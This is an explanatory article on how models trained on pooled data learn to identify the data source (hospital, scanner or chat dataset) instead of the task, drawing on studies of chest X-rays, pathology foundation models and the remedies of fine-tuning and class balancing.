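# Environment labels as shortcut features: when a model learns to identify the training domain instead of the task

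## What does it mean for a model to learn the domain instead of the task?

Researchers often train machine-learning models on examples pooled from several sources, such as chest X-rays from different hospitals, animal scans from different laboratories, or recordings from different robots. Pooling supplies more examples, and more varied ones, than a single source could. But each source leaves traces in its data, such as the look of a particular scanner or a marker in the corner of the image, and sources differ in the cases they collect. If pneumonia is common in the X-rays from one hospital and rare in those from another, a model can score well by recognising the hospital and guessing accordingly. It then fails at hospitals where that pattern doesn't hold. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) describes such a model as recognising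 a sample's origin and predicting its type from that alone, without needing to learn any biology.

### The setting

A *domain*, which many papers call an *environment*, is a source of data with its own statistical distribution. Every example has an input X, such as an image, and a class label Y for the model to predict, such as ill or healthy. A domain label E records which domain the example came from. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes a network as two functions. A feature function F turns the input into a list of numbers F(X), called the *representation*, and a classifier G predicts Y from that list.

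Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts F and G to minimise the average loss over the pooled examples, where the loss penalises wrong or badly calibrated guesses. The domain label E is not part of that average or the network's input, but nothing stops the network from inferring E from X.

Domain generalisation has the more demanding aim of training a model that works on a domain that contributed no training data, such as a new hospital. Guo and colleagues write this as minimising the worst expected loss over the unseen domains. Nobody can compute that loss during training without data from those domains, so every practical method uses a substitute computed from the training domains. The simplest substitute is the average loss over the pooled training data, but a rule can do very well on that average and still do badly on unseen domains.

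### Two clinics

Suppose two clinics contribute equal numbers of images. At clinic A 90% of the patients have a disease, and at clinic B 10% do. Each image contains a real clue to the disease, perhaps a faint shadow, which is right 75% of the time for both ill and healthy patients at both clinics. Each image also shows which clinic it came from, because the scanners differ. The rates come from Guo and colleagues' artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which a digit's colour hints at its domain.

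A *domain shortcut* is a rule that infers the domain from the input and then predicts the class that is common in that domain. In this example, the rule labels everyone at clinic A ill and everyone at clinic B healthy. A model that has learned the task uses the real clue and ignores the clinic.

| Group | Share of pooled data | Accuracy of the domain shortcut | Accuracy of the real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
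| Ill, clinic A | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| Healthy, clinic A | 5% | 0% | 75% |
| Ill, clinic B | 5% | 0% | 75% |
| Healthy, clinic B | 45% | 100% | 75% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% | 75% |

On the pooled data, the shortcut is 15 points more accurate than the real clue. But within either clinic it gives every patient the same answer, so it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The lowest figure in each column, leaving out the last row, is the *worst-group accuracy*, which is 0% for the shortcut and 75% for the real clue. At a third clinic where half the patients are ill, the images may resemble those of clinic A, clinic B, or some of each. If that resemblance is unrelated to who is ill, the shortcut is right 50% of the time, while the real clue is still right 75% of the time.

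Even a model that combines the clinic and the clue optimally makes exactly the same decisions as one that uses the clinic alone. At clinic A, the odds of illness before anyone looks at the clue are 9 to 1. The clue multiplies or divides these odds by 3, so a patient whose clue points to illness has odds of 27 to 1 (a probability of 96%), and one whose clue points to health has odds of 3 to 1 (75%). Both probabilities are above one half, so the best decision is "ill" either way. At clinic B, the corresponding probabilities of illness are 25% and 4%, so the best decision is always "healthy".

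The clue still sharpens such a model's probabilities, which lowers the loss under most training objectives. It affects how patients within one clinic rank by predicted probability, but it never changes a diagnosis. The clinic outweighs the clue only when the rate of the more common class in each clinic exceeds the clue's reliability. With rates of 70% and 30%, the clinic would contribute only ln(7/3), about 0.85, and the real clue would determine the diagnosis whenever the two disagreed.

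Trained models can behave like this ideal calculation. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies a classifier with two binary inputs: a stable one with fixed reliability and a shortcut whose reliability varies between sources. Li proves that logistic regression with a ridge penalty (a standard classifier that penalizes large weights) adopts the shortcut whenever it is more reliable than the stable input in training. If the shortcut is 90% reliable in training and the stable input is 75% reliable, the classifier errs on 50% of cases at a new source where the shortcut is uninformative, while the stable input alone would err on 25%. Collecting more of the same data, if anything, makes the problem worse. For a learner that picks whichever of the two rules has the better training score, Li's bound puts the probability of choosing the shortcut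 at about 99% or more with 400 examples. Other training objectives score the two rules differently, though some also accept the shortcut.

The *domain-class dependence* is the strength of the association between domain and class. Its standard measure is the mutual information I(E;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|E), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class in bits and H(Y|E) is the uncertainty that remains once the domain is known. Half of all patients in the pooled data are ill, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Within each clinic the classes split 90/10, so H(Y|E) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. This gives I(E;Y) = 0.531 bits, while the same calculation for the real clue gives only 0.189 bits. The clinics are invented, but a dependence this strong is realistic. Schuler and Schuler studied a collection of mouse-skull scans from several studies, where the task was to name the mutated gene, and found that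 knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 53% in the clinic example.

### Revealing, predicting and using

People who discuss this failure often run three different conditions together:

- The input reveals the domain, so that a network could recover E from X.
- The domain predicts the class, so that I(E;Y) is above zero in the training data.
- The model uses the domain to predict the class.

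Whether a model uses the domain to predict the class depends on whether the input reveals the domain and whether the domain predicts the class. If the images from two clinics were indistinguishable, a network couldn't infer the clinic from them. If both clinics had the same disease rate, knowing the clinic would not by itself help the network predict disease during training. Even when both conditions hold, the model may still not learn to use the domain.

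How much a model can gain from identifying the domain varies widely. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) pooled clinical notes from two sources and used a classifier to detect records of drug abuse. The rate was 41.1% in one source and 19.8% in the other, a gap they attribute mainly to how each source's notes were sampled. By the formula above, knowing the source gives roughly 0.04 bits of information about the label. Both rates are below one half, so a model that simply guesses the more common class in each source would always predict "no abuse" and gain nothing from telling the sources apart. A model can still use the shortcut by slightly raising its scores for notes that read like those from the first source.

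A model can have a shortcut available and suffer little harm from it. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays from one hospital or two. Across their four collections, the rate of pneumonia ranged from 1.3% to 6.8% and the rate of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from 2.5% to 17.1%, so knowing the hospital could help predict the diagnosis. Adding a second hospital almost always raised worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly but often lowered it for pneumonia. They conjecture that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on identifying the hospital. They also point out that accuracy can improve even if the network makes some use of the shortcut, because the extra data help in other ways. Their conjecture agrees with the other half of Li's analysis, in which logistic regression puts some weight on the shortcut when the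 stable input is always right, but never enough to change a decision.

A network's representation can contain information about an attribute that its predictions barely use. The clearest examples concern attributes of patients, not domains, but the same reasoning applies. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted a patient's sex from the representations with an AUROC of 0.942. (AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) When they removed the linear information about sex, the AUROC for detecting medical findings fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute. The method removes only linear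 information, so the models could still have used sex in a non-linear way.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, report a case closer to the two clinics, because the attribute, age, also predicted the class, acne. Patients with acne in their skin-image dataset were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network's representation contained considerable information about age. They then trained many versions of the network that stored different amounts of this information. Unfairness between age groups did not change systematically with the amount stored (a correlation of −0.177, p = 0.07). A p-value that close to the usual threshold is weak evidence of no effect, and the test measures only harm to fairness, so it would miss any use of age that did not affect fairness. Still, the stored age information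 and the correlation between age and acne were not enough to show that the network relied on age.

Some formal definitions of a shortcut don't require the model to use it. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors of fake speech, which can rely on artefacts such as the length of the silence around the words. It says a shortcut dependency exists when the artefact is associated with the label in the training data and the representation encodes the artefact beyond what the genuine marks of synthesis explain. A detector that encoded the silence but ignored it when classifying would meet both conditions. The paper's experiments do test for use, by altering the silence and measuring whether performance changes.

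### Neighbouring failures

A model can do worse at a new hospital without having taken any shortcut. Suppose the third clinic has an old scanner, and the real clue in its blurry images matches the true class only 65% of the time. A model that relies on the clue drops from 75% to 65%. This is ordinary domain shift, where a change in the inputs lowers the accuracy of nearly every model, including one that learned the right thing. A model that relies on the domain shortcut drops from 90% to 50% even at a clinic where the clue is still right 75% of the time. Rubio and colleagues make the same distinction for speech, where a telephone codec degrades almost any detector but a shortcut fails only when its association with the label breaks. A fall in accuracy at a new site is therefore not enough to tell a shortcut from ordinary domain shift. A shortcut can also go unnoticed, because it would score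 90% again at a new clinic that resembled clinic A and also had 90% of its patients ill.

Many familiar shortcuts don't depend on where the data came from. In a common example, repeated by Guo and colleagues, most pictures of camels have a desert background, and a network learns the desert. The background can vary within a single photographer's album and help separate camels from cows. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, cites other standard cases, including language datasets whose annotators' wording gives away the label and image classifiers that rely on texture. A domain shortcut uses a correlation that has no predictive power within a single domain, as Compton and colleagues note for hospitals. Testing within one domain therefore exposes it, whereas a model that relies on the desert could still pass.

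Schuler and Schuler divide the information that identifies a source into technical acquisition (scanner, protocol, operator), study design (how a laboratory bred or recruited its subjects) and biological background (strain or ancestry, sex, age). They regard only technical acquisition as a pure artefact. The rest is real biology or circumstance that happens to predict the label because of how the data were pooled. Schuler and Schuler call the severe case, in which most labels come from only one or a few sources, *source-nested label confounding*. The two clinics are a milder case because 10% of the pooled patients contradict the shortcut, and those patients make it possible to tell the rules apart. If clinic A had sent only ill patients and clinic B only healthy ones, analysing the pooled data could not show whether a correct answer came from the disease or the scanner.

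### A short history

The idea that a dataset has a recognisable signature dates back at least to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, in which Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to play "Name That Dataset" with images from twelve popular collections. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and on cropped pictures of cars from five collections it reached 61%, against 20% by chance. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in hospital data. Their network identified the source of over 99.9% of the X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A pneumonia detector trained on both sources reached 0.931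 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Larger and more varied datasets have not made the source harder to identify. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) report 84.7% accuracy among three huge web collections, where chance is 33.3%. "Name That Dataset" has since become a common measure of dataset bias, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) cites its use on 15 collections of brain scans. The classifiers in these source-identification tests were trained to name the source, so their results don't show what a network stores when it is trained only to predict the class.

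## Do networks record where data came from when nobody asks them to?

To test whether a network trained for another purpose also encodes the domain of its inputs, researchers freeze the network and try to predict the domain from its features. They nearly always succeed with pathology images, photographs and chat transcripts.

### Two ways to examine a representation

The standard tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on frozen features. The researcher passes examples through the network, records each representation F(X), and trains a logistic regression to predict the domain label E from it. For each domain e, the probe computes a weighted sum wₑ · F(X) + bₑ and picks the domain with the highest sum. Training changes only wₑ and bₑ, so accuracy above chance on fresh examples must come from information already in the features. In most networks the final classifier G also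 computes weighted sums of these features, so G could have used any domain information that a linear probe can extract.

A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the features may hold the domain in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A successful probe can mislead if its training and test examples are related. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, tested seven networks on small patches cut from nine prostate slides. A classifier using the networks' features identified the slide 81% to 90% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 11% by chance. All nine slides came from the same hospital. A probe for the hospital could therefore score well by recognising individual slides, unless the researcher puts all the patches from each slide in either the training set or the test set.

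Nearest-neighbour measures need no training. For each example, the researcher finds the k others with the closest representations and counts how many come from the same domain. This count measures how strongly the domain affects the distances between examples. A probe, by contrast, can predict the domain from a few directions out of a thousand, even if those directions barely affect which examples lie close together.

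### Hospital signatures in pathology

Laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners to stain and scan slices of tissue. Pathology *foundation models* are large networks that developers pretrain on huge collections of these scans and that others then adapt to particular diagnoses. The pretraining is mostly self-supervised, which means the network learns from the images alone, without being given diagnoses or hospital names. For example, it may learn to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image.

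In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten such models. They assembled 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, with 100 patches for each available combination. For every patch they found the k = 50 nearest neighbours and computed a *robustness index*:

Rₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

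Here i indexes the patches, j indexes the neighbours of patch i, y is the cancer type, c is the centre, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Each cancer type in the set comes from a different organ, so patches with the same cancer type also come from the same tissue.

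Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow reached 0.93, and Phikon-v2 only 0.74. De Jong and colleagues write that the index would go to infinity for a representation organised entirely by biology, but the practical ceiling on their data is about 4, still far above Virchow2's score. Even if every neighbour had the right cancer type and the centre had no influence, about a quarter of the neighbours would come from the same centre by chance.

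Linear probes using logistic regression predicted the centre from the features of the ten models with 93% to 99% accuracy, and predicted the cancer type less accurately for every model. Virchow2's features group patches more by cancer type than by centre, but even for this model the probe was 95.7% accurate for the centre and 78.6% accurate for the cancer type.

de Jong and colleagues also traced where wrong predictions came from. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common class among its neighbours, so for each error they could list the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, which had data from all five centres, so that 20% of these neighbours would share the patch's centre by chance. Every model exceeded that figure. For Phikon-v2, the closest wrong-class neighbours came from the patch's own centre in more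 than 95% of cases. When the classifier took a breast patch for colon, in other words, the colon patches that misled it had nearly always come from the same centre.

De Jong later joined Kömen and colleagues in building PathoROB, a larger benchmark with 28 biological classes and 34 centres. It uses a revised index:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same centre. The score excludes neighbours that match on both or on neither, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For any set of neighbours, the old index exceeds 1 exactly when the new one exceeds 0.5. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that none was fully robust.

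The scores depend heavily on the test data. UNI2-h fell just short of the break-even point on de Jong's patches but scores 0.757 on PathoROB, well above it. The change of formula can't explain that, so the difference must come from the images and from how many neighbours each test counts. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for PathoROB's three datasets, and Phikon-v2 gets 0.768 on oesophageal tissue but 0.019 on lymph nodes. This means that on lymph nodes, almost all the neighbours that matched in only one respect came from the same centre.

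Models trained on more data tend to be more robust (across the 20 models, the correlation between the score and training set size was 0.692). But models trained on more data are usually also larger and trained with newer methods, and there are exceptions. Phikon-v2 was trained on more than ten times as many image tiles as Phikon but did worse on de Jong's index (0.74 against 0.84). Midnight-12k was trained on far less data than most of its rivals, yet it matches UNI2-h on PathoROB. More data probably helps, perhaps because it brings in more laboratories, but quantity alone doesn't remove the signature.

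### Signatures in chat datasets

Collections of text differ in who wrote them and why. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, probed a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with conversations between people and chatbots. Their main test used three datasets: WildChat-1M, from free public chatbots; LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a demonstration site and a platform for comparing models; and ShareChat, from conversations that users chose to publish.

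They replaced every chatbot reply with a placeholder, so that the probe had only the user's text and the order of turns. They also deleted obvious giveaways, such as the tags that one dataset inserts in place of personal details. The probe still named the source of 72.5% of conversations, against 33.3% by chance. They then varied the input, the training data and the language model:

| Condition | Accuracy |
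|---|---|
| Standard probe (40,000 training conversations per dataset) | 72.5% |
| Chatbot replies visible | 94.2% |
| Giveaway tags restored | 78.7% |
| User text in lower case | 71.9% |
| First user message only | 68.8% |
| Number of turns and number of user words only | 38.8% |
| Number of turns only | 36.4% |
| 400 training conversations per dataset | 65.3% |
| Smallest language model (0.5 billion parameters) | 69.7% |
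| Largest language model (14 billion parameters) | 73.8% |

Most of the signature is already present in the opening message. Capital letters and length explain very little of it, and differences in subject matter don't explain much either. Suh and Chang selected conversations from pairs of datasets so that both sides had the same mix of topics, requests and follow-ups, and similar lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%, where chance is 50%. It is unclear what the rest of the signature consists of. The datasets differ in recruitment, incentives and period, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

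The frozen features don't hold all the information in the text about where it came from, at least not in linear form. When Suh and Chang trained the language model together with the probe, accuracy rose to 79.3%. The smallest model gained more, rising from 69.7% to 80.3%.

These signatures matter in practice because developers train *user models*, which imitate human users, on such datasets and then test chatbots against them. Suh and Chang trained one user model per dataset, then gave pairs of them the same goals and the same chatbot to talk to. A classifier trained only on real conversations identified the user model's training dataset 59% to 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. In a separate test on 100 arithmetic problems, one chatbot's success rate ranged from 9.6% to 26.8%, depending on the simulated user's training dataset. User models are meant to reproduce their training data,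 so the signature is expected to survive. But a developer who used only one of these user models could easily mistake a quirk of the dataset for a property of the chatbot.

### Why the information stays

Networks record where data came from partly because traces of the source are nearly everywhere in the input. Every pixel of a photograph passes through the same lens, sensor and compression software. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 image networks for traces of the camera. They blacked out the central 95% of each image, which left too little for the networks to recognise objects, so that a probe couldn't guess the camera from the subject of the photo. They also kept each photographer's work entirely in either the training set or the test set. Probes of every network that had learned to match images with captions picked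 the right camera manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and some passed 30%, compared with 11.1% by chance. Those accuracies are modest, but they come from a thin border around the picture. To remove such a trace, a network would have to suppress it across the whole image.

Self-supervised training often gives a network no reason to discard traces of where its data came from, and may reward it for keeping them. Suppose the network must recognise that two crops come from the same slide. The crops share a stain that most other slides in the collection lack, so the stain helps to match them unless the training procedure randomly alters the colours of each crop. These alterations, called *augmentations*, determine which differences the network learns to ignore, and a difference that they never imitate can stay in the representation.

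The evidence fits this account reasonably well. Ramos and colleagues found the strongest traces in the caption-matching networks, and their experiments suggest the cause is the lack of strong augmentation in pretraining. Self-supervised networks generally revealed the least about how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. In pathology, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues used strong augmentation to train a small add-on to a foundation model and saw fewer signs of dataset-specific information (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, 2026).

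Training on a labelled task doesn't remove the trace either. The loss depends on the representation F(X) only through the output of the classifier G. If G is linear, with a weight vector w_c for each class c, then the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to F(X) is Σ_c (p_c − t_c) w_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and t_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This gradient has no component in any direction orthogonal to all the weight vectors. Domain information in such a direction doesn't affect the loss, so the loss exerts no direct pressure to erase it. If the domain also predicts the class, erasing domain information can increase the loss. Penalties on large weights weakly favour erasing this information, but they don't target it specifically.

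### Training the signature out

If networks keep information about the data's source because their training never penalises it, further training that does penalise it should make them more robust. Two studies from 2026 tried this on pathology models. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and raised the mean PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that their paper doesn't disclose the procedure, and presents an open method called SPECTRA.

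SPECTRA uses a collection of tissue samples of 46 types that a laboratory prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. Software has aligned the resulting 91 versions, so the same spot can be found in each. At every training step, the method draws 900 spots in two of these versions. For a tile from one version, the network must pick out the matching tile among all 900 from the other. Leaving aside some extra weights, the loss for spot i is

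−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between tile i in one version and tile j in the other, and τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising these can't help to find the match. Any feature that records them only makes the matching tiles look less alike. The method leaves the original network frozen and trains small inserted adapters, which amount to less than 5% of its parameters.

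| Model | PathoROB score before | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | not tested |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

The weakest models gained the most, and the strong ones converged on roughly 0.9. SPECTRA's figures warrant some caution because its developers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, which they acknowledge biases the scores upward. Developers of new pathology models now publish PathoROB scores alongside accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, so the temptation to select models this way will probably grow.

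Filiot and colleagues give a more concrete demonstration, using the lymph-node images from five Dutch centres on which Phikon-v2 did so badly. They clustered the features and compared the clusters with the known labels, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Before fine-tuning, agreement was 0.46 with the centre and 0.00 with the presence of cancer. Afterwards it was 0.01 with the centre and 0.67 with cancer, although the fine-tuning had used no images from these centres. In the original features, three centres that shared a scanner model formed a single group, while the other two, each with a different scanner, were separate, so the differences between centres largely reflected their equipment.

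The same study may help explain why linear probes find this information so easily. When Filiot and colleagues plotted one model's features for the same tissue on different scanners, each scanner's points formed a similar shape, mainly shifted in position. A linear probe can detect a roughly constant shift because it computes a weighted sum of the features. Filiot and colleagues doubt that subtracting the shift would be enough to remove the scanner's effect, because fine-tuning improved the matching of tissue across scanners deep inside the network as well as at its output. Similarly, Ebbert and Della Corte report in the PathoROB study that standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for each centre, even together, did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

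Both studies found better average results in predicting gene activity and in classifying whole slides after removing the signature. But SPECTRA made models worse on one tissue-classification dataset, drawn from the Cancer Genome Atlas, in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. In that atlas each source code belongs to a single cancer type, so a model can do well by recognising the source. The experiments don't show whether the models got worse because they lost this shortcut or because they lost some real biological information along with the scanner signature.

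### From stored to used

A network can store an attribute and barely use it, as seemed to happen with patients' sex in the chest X-ray models described earlier. A probe can't show how much the network uses an attribute, because the probe learns its own weights, which may be quite different from those of the network's classifier.

Real models can also combine a strong signature with comparatively good generalisation. Of the seven networks that Ebbert and Della Corte tested, HistoEncoder, which had trained only on prostate tissue, made the slide easiest to identify, at 90.3%. It also graded cancer on unfamiliar slides most accurately, at 59.7%. Virchow2 made the slide harder to identify, at 81.0%, but reached only 47.2% on unfamiliar slides. Nine slides are too few to rank the models confidently, but they are enough to show that the network with the weakest signature isn't necessarily the best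 choice.

The errors that de Jong and colleagues traced to same-centre neighbours come closer to showing that a classifier uses information about the centre. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier has to count every feature towards the distance, whereas a trained classifier can give the centre little or no weight. They therefore also tested a logistic regression, which failed more often on the patches that the nearest-neighbour method had misclassified because of the centre. Both methods may have relied on the centre, or those patches may just have been hard to classify.

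Even when a classifier uses the trace, doing so can help or hurt its accuracy. Ramos and colleagues found that traces of image processing helped nearest-neighbour object recognition when images of the same class shared the same processing, and hurt it when images of other classes did. The stored information was the same in both cases. To learn whether a particular prediction depends on the domain signal, a researcher has to change that signal and see whether the prediction changes. A later section describes such tests.

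## Does pooling data from several sources help, and does balancing the classes cure the shortcut?

Pooling gives a network more examples, but it also makes the domain shortcut possible. Compton and colleagues found that adding chest X-rays from a second hospital made the network worse in a little under half of their comparisons. They then tried *balancing*, which means changing the training data so that the class no longer depends on the domain. Balancing repaired most of the damage but sometimes did harm of its own.

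### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues used four public collections and treated each as one hospital: MIMIC (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), NIH (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). They studied nine yes-or-no labels, namely seven conditions, a label for any of the seven, and a label for no finding. Disease rates differ greatly between the collections:

| Condition | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
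|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 20.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 5.5% |

For each label, they trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on images from one hospital and then on images from that hospital plus another. They tested both models on the same images from both hospitals and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (ill and healthy patients at each hospital). Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels give 108 comparisons, and they trained each model with three random seeds.

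Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because the test favoured pooling. It used images from two hospitals, and the pooled network was trained on both while the other was trained on only one. When Compton and colleagues cut the pooled data to the size of the single-hospital data, pooling did harm in 51% of comparisons, so some of its benefit comes from having more images.

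For most conditions, worst-group accuracy fell further when the added hospital had a low disease rate relative to the first. Predictions from a regression on the log of the ratio between the two rates, with separate terms for each disease, correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes. Adding NIH data lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of cases, and adding MIMIC data lowered it in 33%.

The pooled data are the same whichever hospital comes first, so the domain-class dependence can't explain why the order matters. The order changes only the single-hospital network used for comparison. NIH has about 1,500 images with pneumonia and MIMIC about 16,600, so adding MIMIC to NIH supplies many more cases, while adding NIH to MIMIC supplies few and still introduces a strong link between hospital and disease.

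### Did the networks use the hospital?

To test whether the shortcut caused the losses, Compton and colleagues split the test images into two groups. The *shortcut group* contains the images the shortcut would label correctly, which show ill patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and healthy patients at the other. The *leftover group* contains the rest. If a network starts to rely on which hospital an image came from, its accuracy should rise on the shortcut group and fall on the leftover group. Both changes occurred in 37 of the 47 harmed cases.

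The shortcut explains the 37 cases, taken together, better than the alternative that adding a hospital with few ill patients made the network less likely to diagnose the disease anywhere. If that were the cause, accuracy would fall for ill patients at both hospitals and rise for healthy patients at both, so the shortcut group and the leftover group would each contain one gain and one loss. That could produce the observed pattern in some cases, but there is no reason to expect it in most of them. The other ten cases may have a different cause.

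Compton and colleagues also point out that the worst group belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47 cases where pooling did harm. This is weaker evidence, because by their figures the same was true in 48 of the 61 cases where pooling helped. Ill patients at the hospital with the lower disease rate are always in the leftover group, and they would often be the hardest to classify anyway.

The networks had the information they needed to take the shortcut. Compton and colleagues froze 90 of them, one for each label and each of ten training sets (the four hospitals and the six pairs), and trained linear probes to identify the hospital from their features. They probed ill and healthy patients separately so that the probes couldn't use the disease to identify the hospital. The features of every network separated the hospitals almost perfectly, even hospitals missing from its training data.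 The same features predicted the disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy, although the networks had been trained for that task. In the probes that Compton and colleagues inspected, the weights were spread fairly evenly over the 1,024 features, so deleting a few features would not remove the signal.

They also trained networks to identify the hospital from a small square cut from the centre of each 224 × 224 image. From an 8 × 8 pixel square, a network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. It could identify the exact hospital 73.0% of the time, against 25% by chance.

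None of this explains why median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16 for pneumonia but 0.36 for cardiomegaly, since the networks for both conditions encoded the hospital almost perfectly. The gap fits the conjecture that networks rely on the hospital when the disease is hard to see. Compton and colleagues also mention that the hospitals may have labelled the same disease differently, but they tested neither explanation directly.

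Adding data from a second hospital can also do harm without any shortcut. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,500 patients from one hospital, added patients from another, and tested only on the first. Depending on the pair, the added data could raise the AUC by 0.08 or lower it by 0.01. A pure domain shortcut would not explain the drop, because it would shift the scores of all patients at a hospital together, leaving their ranking, and so the AUC within that hospital, unchanged.

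Shen and colleagues blame ordinary differences between the hospitals' patients and records. A measure of how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart weakly predicted how badly a model trained at one did at the other (a correlation of −0.30). Differences in death rates weren't a significant predictor.

### How balancing works

There are two common ways to balance a dataset. *Undersampling* discards examples from the larger groups. In the strictest version, which *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) sets out formally, every group formed by crossing domain with class shrinks to the size of the smallest. *Reweighting* keeps every example but multiplies its loss by

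w = P(Y) / P(Y|E)

so that examples of a class that is rare in their domain count for more. For 1,000 images from the two clinics described earlier, the methods give:

| Group | Images | Left after undersampling | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, clinic A | 450 | 50 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Healthy, clinic A | 50 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Ill, clinic B | 50 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Healthy, clinic B | 450 | 50 | 0.56 | 250 |

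Either way, the odds of illness before looking at the clue become 1 to 1 at both clinics. Every diagnosis then depends only on the real clue, and accuracy is 75% in all four groups.

Compton and colleagues used a milder form of undersampling, discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until its rate matched the other's. This removes the domain-class dependence but leaves the classes unequal. At the two clinics, it would mean discarding healthy patients from clinic B until 90% of its patients were ill. The odds of illness would then be 9 to 1 at both clinics, and since the clue changes the odds only by a factor of 3, the best decision would be "ill" for every patient. Worst-group accuracy would still be 0%, even without the domain shortcut. The X-rays have the opposite imbalance. Matching NIH to MIMIC for pneumonia leaves about 14 images without pneumonia for every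 image with it, so ill patients can remain the worst group even without a shortcut.

Undersampling also discards a lot of data. Under this procedure, the share of images kept from the hospital with the lower rate is the lower rate divided by the higher one. The loss is therefore largest when the rates differ most, which is also when knowing the hospital helps most in predicting the label. Matching NIH to MIMIC for pneumonia discards 81% of the NIH images, and matching PadChest to CheXpert for edema discards 95% of the PadChest images.

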